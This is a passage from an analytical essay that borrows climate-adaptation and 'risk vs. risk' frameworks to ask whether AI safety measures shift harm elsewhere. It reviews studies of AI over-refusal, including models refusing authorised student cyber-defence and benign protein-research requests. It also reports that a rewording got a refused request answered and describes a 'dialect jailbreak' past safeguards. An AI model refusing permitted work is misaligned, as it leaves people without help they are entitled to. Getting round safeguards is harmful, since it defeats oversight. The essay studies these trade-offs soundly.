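| Rural Jamalpur | None | 146,000 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Sirajganj town | Stronger | 160,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Gaibandha town | Weaker | 68,000 | 1 | 1 |

The death rate was higher in the better-protected area of each pair, but the comparison is based on eight or nine deaths. One more death in Gaibandha town would have reversed the result for the towns, and two or three more in rural Jamalpur would have reversed it for the countryside. Differences this small can easily arise by chance.

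Ferdous and colleagues describe the differences as limited and advise caution. They checked that the flood covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected land (59% and 55%), but not whether it reached the places where most people lived. Literacy also differed, at 74.5% in Gaibandha town and 63.2% in Sirajganj, which may have affected how people responded to warnings.

The study also compared places during one flood, so it cannot show that mortality increased over time. Across Bangladesh, deaths per square kilometre flooded fell considerably between 1974 and 2017. Other researchers attribute this to better forecasts and warnings, education and experience of earlier floods. The levees may have made people behind them less prepared than they would otherwise have been, but "actually increased" misdescribes what the study found.

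The evidence that more people settled behind the levees is stronger. The two towns grew at similar rates before the levee existed, but Sirajganj grew much faster afterwards. The researchers also compared two other districts over 30 years. The protected one gained 22 people per square kilometre each year, while the unprotected one gained 10. The levee may not have caused all the growth, since governments have more reason to protect towns that are already growing. Ferdous and colleagues describe protection as encouraging settlement, which in turn creates demand for more protection.

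People behind the levee also benefited. They suffered less damage from ordinary floods, and their local economy grew more. In the protected rural area, 42% of people had electricity, twice the share in the unprotected one. A fair account of the levee would weigh these yearly gains against the greater losses in a severe flood.

### New Orleans before Katrina

New Orleans had 27 major river floods or hurricane disasters in its first 288 years, about one every 11 years. Kates and colleagues describe how the city rebuilt each time, often expanded, and raised its levees to withstand a storm like the last one. A stronger storm then overwhelmed the levees. In 1927, when a Mississippi flood threatened the city, the authorities deliberately shifted the danger by dynamiting a levee downstream, which flooded the residents of St. Bernard Parish.

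In 1965 Hurricane Betsy destroyed 27,000 houses and displaced more than 300,000 people. The levees that followed doubled the protected area, and new suburbs spread across drained land towards Lake Pontchartrain. *Katrina's Costly Wake*, a report by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, says that most of the buildings in the district of New Orleans East were built after Betsy, and that the US Army Corps of Engineers extended levees into empty wetlands there specifically to encourage development. Kates and colleagues likewise report that planners used the expected benefits of new development to justify the levee project.

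Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005, forty years after Betsy. Major floodwalls failed within hours, and water covered about 80% of the city. *Business Return in New Orleans* reports that neighbourhoods below sea level, about half of the metropolis, took six to twelve feet of water, while those above it took at most three feet. Kates and colleagues estimate that 1,570 Louisiana residents died, most of them from New Orleans, and that the city lost $40–50 billion. Four months later, only about 37% of the city's people were living there.

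Developers and suburban homeowners had gained from four decades of growth on protected land. Failures in evacuation and rescue hit Black, poor, elderly and infirm residents hardest. Scientists and journalists had warned for several years that a major hurricane would strike and that an estimated 130,000 people would struggle to leave because they had no car or were housebound, in hospital or in care.

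Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, argues that the federal government's efforts to make hazardous areas safer substantially increased the potential for catastrophic loss. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Hurricane Katrina and the Perversity Thesis* warns, however, that claims about protection backfiring usually rest on plausible guesses about cause and effect that rarely survive scrutiny. Shortly after Katrina, for instance, conservative commentators blamed the broken levees on an environmental group's lawsuit.

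The safe development paradox explains why so many houses in New Orleans stood on low ground. The water got in partly because the protection itself failed, as some floodwalls gave way from below. Stronger walls might have saved those suburbs from that storm, but they would probably also have attracted more building and left the city exposed to a larger storm.

### Treating climate as the only problem in Afar

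Afar is a dry region in north-eastern Ethiopia with about 1.4 million people, more than 80% of them herders. It has had repeated severe droughts, during which herders depend on moving to other grazing land. Magnan and colleagues describe how moving had become harder for reasons other than the climate. Sugar plantations had taken over pasture, an irrigation dam had contributed to flooding of grazing land and settlements, and groups were in conflict. Herders who had settled could no longer move in search of water.

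Since 2010 the region's adaptation policies have promoted irrigated farming and work other than herding. These can make people less dependent on rain, but unreliable rain was not the herders' only problem. The new farms took over some of the grazing land that herders needed most in a drought. Some influential people became irrigation farmers, though even they found it an unreliable living. Others took their animals further away, which sometimes worsened conflicts, and many gave up herding to trade or make charcoal for very little money.

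The loss of pasture began decades before these policies, so they could not have started it, and the case study has no figures separating their effect from the plantations'. But the case study does show how a plan to reduce climate risk can speed up an existing process that makes people vulnerable. Eriksen and colleagues report a similar case in Gambella, also in Ethiopia, where resettlement and agricultural programmes closed off land that people had relied on during floods and droughts. Some groups became more vulnerable, and political tensions grew.

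### An artificial island in the Maldives

The Maldives created the island of Hulhumalé by reclaiming land from the sea near its crowded capital, Malé. It stands about two metres above the current sea level, with defences around most of its shore. Magnan and colleagues reported in 2016 that it covered about 2 km², and that planners expected it to reach 7 km² by 2040 and to house between a third and a half of the country's people by 2050.

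The harm came early, when construction, particularly large-scale dredging, badly damaged the surrounding reefs. The benefits may last much longer, because the island brings people from scattered communities to a better-protected place and relieves pressure on the outer islands' environment. Researchers expected the sea to rise by about half a metre by 2100, which would still leave the island above average sea level, but with less margin against storms and high waves.

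Magnan and colleagues leave open whether Hulhumalé is a success. It looks good compared with a future in which the same people remain on small, poorly defended islands, but worse compared with one in which planners find a way to protect them without destroying reefs. The safe development paradox is also a concern. If half of the national population that planners expected in 2050 lived on Hulhumalé, it would hold about 250,000 people, or nearly 36,000 per square kilometre, making it almost as crowded as Malé was in 2016. If the defences failed, the same flood would hit a large part of the nation.

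### Four dimensions of maladaptation

Magnan and colleagues use their cases to identify four dimensions that planners should examine: space, multiple drivers, process and time. Space matters because a project can relieve pressure in one place by moving it to a connected one, as the sandbags did at Leisure Bay. They would count a project as adaptive only if its planners consider the damage it does and arrange compensation. Hulhumalé partly meets this condition by relieving pressure on the outer islands. Magnan and colleagues do not settle how far from a project its planners should look for harm.

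The "multiple drivers" are the causes of vulnerability, including poverty, conflict and bad government as well as the climate. Planners in Afar concentrated on drought and paid too little attention to who was losing land. But Magnan and colleagues count a project as maladaptive only if it makes people or ecosystems more exposed or sensitive to climate hazards, because nobody could do anything to avoid maladaptation if it covered every social and economic cause.

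They use "process" to mean that vulnerability keeps changing. A project may reduce it for a while, but population growth, a weaker economy or a harsher climate can then increase it again. The Bangladeshi roads could therefore be a good investment in their first decade but harmful in their fourth. Planners need to keep checking and adjusting a project after building it.

Whether a project counts as maladaptive can depend on when it is judged. Magnan and colleagues try to avoid choosing a date by asking whether the project causes irreversible harm. If it does, they would call it maladaptive even if its other effects are uncertain. One of their examples is tourist development that destroys coral reefs. This test is useful because planners can apply it before they build, but it is hard to reconcile with how Magnan and colleagues treat Hulhumalé. If the reefs there never recover, the island would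 count as maladaptive however many people it keeps safe. They also say that some immediate damage is justifiable as part of a longer-term strategy, but they give no rule for deciding when permanent damage is worth it.

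## How can the climate types be used to classify AI safety measures?

Climate researchers classify maladaptation in two main ways. Juhola and colleagues classify it by where the harm ends up, while Barnett and O'Neill classify it mostly by how a measure causes the harm. A classification of AI safety measures can use both, with one axis for where the risk goes and another for the mechanism that moves it. Separate axes help because the same mechanism can send harm to several places, so a developer who knows only the mechanism will not know where to look for the harm.

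### Where the risk goes

A safety measure can move risk to other users, to other providers, to a later period, or to a different behaviour of the same system.

Other users bear the risk when a measure blocks legitimate requests along with harmful ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which examines attempts to police the use of AI in scientific publishing, observes that sophisticated people may learn to evade a control while its mistakes continue to harm ordinary users.

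Risk moves to other providers when people refused by one service go to a less careful one. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of how chatbots reproduce the language of domestic abusers, concludes that the most permissive widely available system sets the effective level of safety. That is true for people willing to switch, but casual users may not bother.

Withholding a powerful model can push risk later, since attackers may eventually get a similar model elsewhere. If defenders use the time to fix weaknesses, less harm occurs overall. The delay counts as displacement only if it makes the later harm worse than it would have been, for example because defenders also went without the model and fixed nothing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open-weight release decisions, likewise concludes that the value of withholding depends on whose access it delays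 and what those delays prevent.

Finally, a measure can suppress one kind of bad behaviour while another kind persists or grows in the same system. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, the 16-language study also titled *Alignment Backfire*, Fukui (2026) argues that safety instructions reduce openly harmful output, which developers test for, but move risk into the behaviour of groups of AI agents, which they rarely measure. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, compares this to patients who learn to express remorse in therapy without changing how they act.

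Climate definitions of maladaptation already cover harm to other people and harm that occurs later. A change in the form of a system's behaviour has no close climate equivalent, because structures such as seawalls have no behaviour to retrain.

### How the risk gets there

The five mechanisms below adapt Barnett and O'Neill's five types. The AI examples are hypothetical, and the measure in each could also shift risk to places not listed.

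| Mechanism | Climate example | AI example | Where the risk goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding the hazard | Air conditioning adds to emissions | Good safeguards persuade a company to build a much more powerful model, which later fails | Later periods |
| Burdening those least able to cope | Higher water bills hurt poor households most | A model refuses to help a small clinic's only technician remove malicious software | Other users |
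| Forgoing a better measure | A city builds a desalination plant when recycling water would cost less | A company spends its whole safety budget on stopping its model from writing fraudulent emails, and nothing on helping people recognise them | Other providers, whose models still write the emails |
| Weakening others' protection | Households stop saving water | A hospital stops checking a chatbot's answers because the chatbot has a filter | Another form of behaviour: subtle errors that the filter misses |
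| Narrowing later choices | Debts and contracts tie a city to one plant | Customers tired of refusals rebuild their products around an open-weight model that nobody can recall | Other providers |

The closest equivalent in AI to raising greenhouse gas emissions is making the systems themselves more powerful. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that safety measures can make failures worse by delaying them, using the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. A fall from four feet would do little damage, but chalk improves the climber's grip, so the climber falls from much higher up. The argument applies to AI if a failure is inevitable, failures get worse as systems get more powerful, and safety measures only postpone the first failure until the system is more powerful. Under those assumptions, it is better not to add the safety measure. The conclusion does not follow if the measure prevents the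 failure altogether or if people use the extra time to prepare for it.

A refusal counts as burdening those least able to cope only if it hurts them more than it hurts others. An experienced security analyst can reword a refused question or ask a colleague. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) points out that an automated defence system may be unable to do either, and *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) raises a similar worry that an abrupt refusal may leave people in severe distress with nobody to talk to.

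Forgoing a better measure differs from the other types because the measure itself need not move any risk. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, explains the difference with a hospital. Treating one patient takes time and medicine away from another because resources are scarce, whereas a drug's side effects would remain even with unlimited supplies. Wiener wants analysts to keep the two problems separate. Forgoing a better measure still belongs in the table because safety budgets are limited. Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation to AI to happen by default, but think that adapting enough will require deliberate action and considerable investment. A developer's filter may not use up money for adaptation, though, since the developer might never have paid to train a bank's staff.

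Claims that one protection weakens another also need evidence. Some climate researchers fear that governments would cut emissions less if they could cool the Earth artificially, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, report mixed findings. Many studies found no such effect, or found that the prospect of cooling made people more willing to cut emissions.

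If an attacker merely switches from one chatbot to an equally capable one, none of the five mechanisms applies. The first chatbot's refusal has failed to stop the attacker, but it has left nobody worse off. The refusal becomes maladaptive if the switch makes something worse. For example, the first provider might have warned the police, while the new one keeps no records. The refusal would then have weakened someone else's protection.

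### Graham and Wiener's scheme

Long before chatbots, researchers on health and environmental regulation had noticed that reducing one risk can increase another. Whipple's *Redistributing Risk* gives the example of the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives had been studied less and might have been no safer. But Whipple also thought that many, if not most, safety measures work without conspicuously shifting risk.

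John Graham and Jonathan Wiener described the problem in general terms in their book *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). In their terminology, the "target risk" is the risk a measure is meant to reduce, and a "countervailing risk" is any risk it increases. They classify countervailing risks by whether they are of the same type as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. Esty's review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, sets out the four combinations. The regulatory examples below come from Esty and Wiener, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

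| Name | Type of risk | People affected | Example from regulation | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more and save less fuel | A fraudster whom one chatbot refuses uses another against the same victim |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer but raises the risk of infection | A filter spares a distressed user bad advice but leaves that user isolated |
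| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A well-organised community keeps out an incinerator, which goes to a less influential one | Large companies get early access to a model and fix their software, so attackers turn to small ones |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Removing asbestos protects a building's occupants but may injure the workers who remove it | A block on questions about poisons stops a nurse from checking a dose |

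Graham and Wiener's scheme is better for judging a measure, because it identifies what harm occurs and who suffers it. The fraudster's victim suffers the same harm whichever company's chatbot wrote the email. The two-axis classification is better for finding the harm. The first company would record only a successful refusal, so its staff would have to look at other providers to learn that the fraud went ahead.

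Regulators have the same difficulty. Esty reports that Graham and Wiener found regulators often ignore countervailing risks, especially when these are spread thinly over many people or fall outside the regulator's responsibilities. The people who bear these risks have an "omitted voice" in the decision. Wiener attributes the problem mainly to fragmentation, not carelessness. In a hospital, for example, one specialist may prescribe a drug without knowing about an allergy that another specialist has recorded. AI companies are at least as fragmented, since they compete with each other and each sees mainly its own users.

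The two traditions are compatible, since Wiener and colleagues treat maladaptation as a countervailing risk of adapting to climate change. Their example is seawalls that interfere with marine ecosystems. They stress that finding such a risk does not by itself justify abandoning a measure. The risk may be small compared with the protection gained, and if it is large, a different design may still reduce the target risk.

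### Weighing protection against displacement

Wiener's rule is to choose the option whose reduction in the target risk most exceeds its increase in countervailing risks. Two familiar alternatives give bad answers. "Do no harm" would rule out almost every medicine, since most have side effects. "Ignore side effects" has had serious defenders, including the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that agencies should keep their analysis narrow and trust other agencies to look after the interests they neglect. Wiener objects that some people have no agency looking after them.

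A simple formula illustrates how this could work for an AI safety measure:

Net reduction in harm = B(1 − ds) − c

B is the harm the measure blocks, d is the share of that harm that reappears elsewhere, and s is how severe the displaced harm is compared with the original. Bystanders, such as people whose legitimate requests the model refuses, lose c.

Suppose a refusal blocks 100 units of harm (B = 100) and 60% of it reappears elsewhere (d = 0.6). The displaced harm is 1.2 times as severe (s = 1.2), perhaps because the other service does nothing to limit the damage, so it amounts to 72 units. That leaves a reduction of 28 units, or 18 after subtracting the 10 units that bystanders lose (c = 10). If the displaced harm were instead 1.6 times as severe, it would amount to 96 units, and the measure would do more harm than good, with a net result of −6. With the other numbers unchanged, the measure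 breaks even when s is 1.5.

These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that a measure can backfire only if the displaced harm is worse than the original or bystanders lose something. Otherwise the result cannot be negative, because at most all of the harm reappears. A critic who shows only that attackers can go elsewhere has therefore shown that the measure may be useless, not that it is harmful.

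A positive result is also not enough to justify a measure. Suppose another measure blocks only 50 units of harm, but just 20% of that harm reappears, at the same severity, and bystanders lose 5 units. Its net reduction is 35, almost twice the refusal's 18. The loss from forgoing a better measure therefore enters the calculation only when someone compares the alternatives.

Estimating the inputs fairly is harder than doing the sum. The displaced share should include only harm the measure causes. Wiener similarly counts the injury risk to workers who clean up toxic waste only to the extent that it exceeds the risk in the jobs they would otherwise have done. Wiener also warns against assuming the worst about the target risk while demanding firm proof of any side effect, which would lead a developer to overrate nearly every safeguard. Critics will underrate safeguards if they assume that every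 blocked attacker finds another model.

The formula leaves out any side benefits of a measure, which would have to be added, and its single total hides who gains and who loses. By 1997, according to figures Wiener cites from the US road safety regulator, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The net gain is large, but it would be little comfort to the children's parents. It does not mean the deaths were unavoidable, since a better airbag could save more adults and kill fewer children.

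Wiener adds that risks differ in kind, so weighing them takes more than arithmetic. In one survey, people preferred a given chance of dying from a sudden injury to the same chance of dying from cancer, by a factor of about two. It is at least as hard to say how many unanswered medical questions are as bad as one successful fraud.

### Where the analogy fails

Attackers deliberately try to get around AI safety measures. People in climate cases respond to protection too, but a family that moves behind a levee is not trying to defeat it. A criminal whose request is refused may reword it, split it into harmless-looking parts or try another model. Companies also respond deliberately to regulation, and Paz considers this a rational adaptation to the rules.

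Attackers can respond deliberately to a safety measure, which makes displacement more likely when they are determined and well funded. It can also make displacement less likely, because an attacker can give up. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud on impulse may lose interest after one refusal. The share of misuse that is displaced therefore depends on who is asking, and a refusal may prevent a good deal of casual misuse even where there are many substitutes.

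Substitutes for an AI model also appear within months, whereas a seawall or desalination plant lasts for decades. The research organisation Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put it at four to seven months.

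Displacement is therefore less likely soon after a developer restricts a new capability, and more likely once others have caught up. Suppose the displaced share in the earlier example rises from 10% to 80% over a year, while the displaced harm remains 1.2 times as severe. The net reduction falls from 78 to −6, although the developer has changed nothing. Bystanders lose the same amount throughout, even when the measure hardly protects anyone. The severity could also change. A less capable substitute may do less damage, but users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which could make the displaced harm worse.

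One advantage of the speed of change is that a developer who notices a filter backfiring can revise it in days, while a city cannot easily move a seawall. This makes lasting displacement of risk less likely, provided that someone is looking for it.

AI also has no common measure like tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a climate policy leads industry to emit methane instead of carbon dioxide, it has displaced a risk, but analysts can convert both gases into the same unit and check whether the total has fallen. Nobody can add wrongly refused questions, stolen passwords and weapons risks into one total. The usual measure for emissions doesn't work for climate adaptation either, so this difference between AI and climate matters less than it may seem. A researcher weighing a seawall's damage to a reef against the houses it protects faces much the same problem as an AI developer.

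The lack of a common measure makes displacement more likely to go unnoticed and therefore to continue, although it does not itself displace harm. A developer can easily count the refusals on its own service but has no direct way to count the frauds that refused users went on to commit with another service.

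## Do refusals and filters move harm onto other users?

A developer's count of refusals includes requests from both attackers and people who had good reasons to ask. Over-refusal shifts risk only if it leaves people with good reasons to ask in more danger, and researchers have mostly counted refusals without tracking what happened to the users afterward.

### How resemblance produces false positives

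A typical content filter is a model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. It scores how closely each request resembles the harmful examples and blocks any request that scores above a threshold. A harmless request that scores above the threshold is a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users. A model's own refusals have no explicit threshold, but the model also sometimes refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

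These errors affect some users much more than others. Requests for recipes or help with a spreadsheet will rarely come near the threshold, but a hospital's security analyst who studies malicious software has to ask much the same questions as the people who write it. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand across all users could block a third of the analyst's harmless requests.

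### Students defending computer networks

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend working computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at the company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 requests for help from the competition. It counted every refusal as a mistake because the organisers had authorised the students' work.

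The three models in the study refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers chose as an example of a safety-focused model, refused 19.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. These figures include vague answers that avoided practical detail as well as flat rejections.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 words attackers also use, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others. These percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained such a word and that the models refused 36 of them. Almost nine in ten refusals (255) were for requests with none of the words.

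This suggests that the refusals depended on more than vocabulary. As a further test, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used only the listed words and any claims of authorisation scored 0.572. Removing a few words from a blocklist would therefore not have solved the problem.

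The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about reading activity logs. The study does not report how many requests each category contained, so the highest rates may be based on only a few requests.

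The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The refusal rate reached 50% when a request contained both a claim of authorisation and one of the 11 words, but judging by the percentages, there were only about ten such requests. When the researchers rewrote requests to remove the signs of authorisation, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because the researchers describe the rewritten requests as ones the models had refused, and models vary enough that they would probably have answered a few of the original requests on a second attempt.

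One explanation the researchers offer is that attackers often pretend to have permission, so a model may learn to treat claims of permission as a warning sign. This makes some sense, since anyone can claim to be on the defending team. One student, who wanted to train a team, asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. Llama refused, but complied when the researchers reworded the request, even though an attacker could have sent either version.

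All three models date from 2024. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to", so the labels are rough. In a sample of 200 responses, the search labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled only 35%. The true refusal rate is therefore probably below 12.2%, but it is unclear by how much, because the sample, half of which the search flagged, was not typical of the whole set.

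The study also did not measure whether refusals harmed the defenders. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. A student who is refused can often find help another way and may lose only a minute, but a minute can matter during an attack, and attackers who use models without safeguards lose no time to refusals. These refusals plausibly moved risk onto defenders, but the study shows only that the models often refused to help them.

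### Which groups do refusals protect?

A model should refuse to write abuse, whoever the target is. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether models do. They collected 800 templates for hateful or stereotyping requests, such as one for an essay on why members of some group should not hold important jobs in technology firms. They inserted each of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, into every template and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

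Among nationalities, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican and least often when the target was American, Canadian or French. They refused more often for Jews and Muslims than for Christians, atheists or Taoists, and more often for transgender people than for men or women. Among sexual orientations, they refused least often for heterosexual people. GPT-4o's gender differences, however, were small enough to be chance. When the researchers combined a group that drew more refusals with one that drew fewer, the models generally refused about as often as they did for the first group alone.

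This unequal protection is different from displacement, because a model that refuses to insult Mexicans but agrees to insult the French leaves the French no worse off than a model that insults everybody. Harm would shift only if people chose a new target after a refusal. Khorramrouz and Levy did not test this, and it seems unlikely for someone with a particular grudge. However, they found that users could exploit the gaps to get abuse about the protected groups as well, so the gaps weaken the safeguard for everyone.

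Some inequality in protection may be defensible, since abuse probably does more damage to a group that already faces violence or discrimination. But that would not explain why women were among the least protected. The study did not measure how severe the abuse was. It used only English, ran each request once and relied on mostly synthetic templates. Its classifier identified full refusals reliably but often confused partial refusals with compliance, so the figures for full refusals are more trustworthy than those for partial refusals or compliance.

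### Does protection depend on who is asking?

A safeguard can also treat users differently according to how they describe themselves or how they write. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics to complete. In three versions of the test, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no self-description and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

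Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete 1,743 sentences. It refused outright in only 38 cases and evaded the task in the rest, for example by asking for the full prompt. Gemma gave evasive replies to 630 of roughly 2,200 requests from users who said they were Black. After adjusting for the difficulty of each sentence, Haq and Saldías estimate that saying one was Black rather than White raised the chance of a refusal or evasion by 7.5 percentage points.

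Evasive replies were much rarer when users wrote in dialect than when they gave a personal description, with 116 for African American English and 16 for Singlish. Most of this drop seems to come from leaving out the description, because control users who wrote in standard English without one received only 95 evasive replies. Haq and Saldías call the drop a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets round the model's safeguards, but only Singlish drew clearly fewer evasive replies than standard English. The researchers also composed just one sentence for each dialect, so the Singlish effect could come from that sentence and not from the dialect.

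Haq and Saldías also argue that dialect speakers get less protection from unpleasant content. They used an automatic classifier to score how negatively each completed sentence portrayed its subject, then subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Compared with answers to White users, answers were 0.008 less negative when users said they were Singaporean and 0.016 more negative when they wrote in Singlish. The corresponding figures for Black users were 0.005 and 0.006. These differences are tiny on a score that runs from 0 to 1.

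A blunter answer is also not necessarily worse. In one example, users who said they were Black or Singaporean mostly read vague references to a politician's legal trouble, while those who wrote in dialect learned that he had been to prison for corruption, which is more negative but also more useful. The study gives reasonable evidence that one small model treated people differently once they stated their race, but little evidence that people who write in dialect are exposed to more harm.

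### False accusations by AI-text detectors

Universities, journals and conferences use detectors that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. These also rely on resemblance, so an honest author whose prose looks machine-made can be accused of cheating. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, which draws on 230 publications and institutional records, classes false positives as a side effect of such controls. It lists them with other burdens that controls can shift onto people, such as the work of checking and risks to confidentiality. It separates these side effects from evasion because a control can harm people even when nobody is trying to evade it.

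When rule-breakers learn to evade a detector, innocent people can make up a larger share of those it flags. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 break its rules on the use of AI. A detector catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,000 honest papers. The conference then accuses 600 guilty authors and 180 innocent ones, so 23% of the accused are innocent. If the guilty authors learn to reword their text so that the detector catches only 10% of them, the conference accuses 100 guilty authors and the same 180 innocent ones, so 64% of the accused are innocent.

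The numbers are invented, and the review finds less direct evidence about how authors adapt to controls than about the controls themselves. It also notes that a detector's good benchmark results do not establish that it deters anyone or that its burdens are distributed fairly. But the example is a clear case of harm moving to other people. The conference protects the integrity of its papers, and the 180 innocent authors have to prove they wrote their own work, which they would not have had to do without the detector.

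### Is over-refusal a necessary price?

One reply is that developers can fix over-refusal without making models less safe. If so, some models should refuse fewer harmless requests than others without helping more attackers. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *RefusalBench*. They work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and are concerned that a single refusal can halt an automated research project.

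They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks. The versions had nearly the same wording, but the protein came from humans (benign), a dangerous germ (borderline), or an organism or toxin under the tightest controls (dual-use). They ran each of the 141 requests five times on 19 models in May 2026. A separate set of 15 requests was openly for help making something more harmful, and any well-designed model should refuse these. The table shows the share of requests that each of six models refused.

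| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Models that refused more benign requests were not necessarily better at catching harmful ones. Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful request and only 3% of the benign ones, while Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything. The two Claude models offer stronger evidence because they come from the same developer, Anthropic. The newer one refused more than twice as many benign requests as its predecessor but showed no additional protection on the benchmark, since the predecessor had already refused every dual-use and every openly harmful request.

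Grok answered 18% of the dual-use requests, which makes its result less impressive if those requests were truly dangerous. Weidener and colleagues score models by subtracting the benign refusal rate from the dual-use refusal rate, which treats every dual-use refusal as correct. But they wrote the requests as legitimate research, and a vaccine scientist might send one. How much over-refusal remains depends on whether refusing that scientist counts as harm to a bystander or as an acceptable loss.

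Anthropic's four models in the study refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme from one. Both tasks are benign, but designing an enzyme looks more like making something dangerous. Nearly all the refusals gave the same kind of reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter with a few standard replies. The rates therefore describe Anthropic's whole service, not just the models.

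### What developers report

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports on testing and risk that accompany a new model. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with stronger and weaker safeguards, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on topics such as users' wellbeing and bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive subjects. But Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards on the public version, so the results include the model's own refusals but not the filter's.

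Outside testers who used Fable 5 with its filter got different results. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the filter sent about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, another testing company, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A filter can have a low average refusal rate and still block almost everything some users ask, so a developer that publishes only the average will overlook the users most affected.

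Anthropic has since reduced these errors. The company said Fable 5.1 would intervene in 85% fewer medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1's filter also blocked significantly fewer tasks than Fable 5's in a sample of real cybersecurity work that another model had classified as purely defensive. In Anthropic's own tests with an automated attacker, the new version resisted attacks about as well as the old one. This is good evidence that a developer can reduce false positives without losing much protection, although Anthropic was assessing its own product.

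Some of the improvement came from Anthropic's decision to let every user look for weaknesses in source code. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that attackers are more likely to have, though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for it. Some of the remaining over-refusal is deliberate. Fable 5.1 blocks more defensive work than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model that could do more damage. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor on coding tests related to cybersecurity but also over-refused more.

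### Making refusals cost less

Training can also reduce false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied how the refusals in a model's training data were written, for example by keeping the reasons for declining and dropping the statement of refusal. The changes meant to reduce false refusals barely changed the model's results on six tests of general ability, such as arithmetic and reasoning about everyday objects, but those tests did not measure whether the model still stopped attackers.

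Another approach is to refuse less bluntly. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious. Giving general information without practical detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But such replies don't necessarily give people what they need. A defender who asks how to remove malicious software and receives general remarks about security has still not been helped, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* counted such replies as refusals. Sending blocked requests to an older model, as Anthropic does, may reduce the harm further, since the user at least gets a real attempt at an answer.

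None of these methods can tell apart two people who send the same words for opposite reasons. A developer needs information from outside the conversation to do that. Anthropic gives vetted life scientists access to a version with looser biological safeguards, and in September 2026 it planned to do the same for security workers. Vetting lets the developer check claims of authorisation, which the students in the competition had no way to prove. But it also moves some of the burden onto people who cannot easily prove who they are. A hospital's security team can probably pass the checks, but a small clinic's only technician may not have time to apply while malicious software is spreading through its computers.

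## Do restrictions send users to less careful providers?

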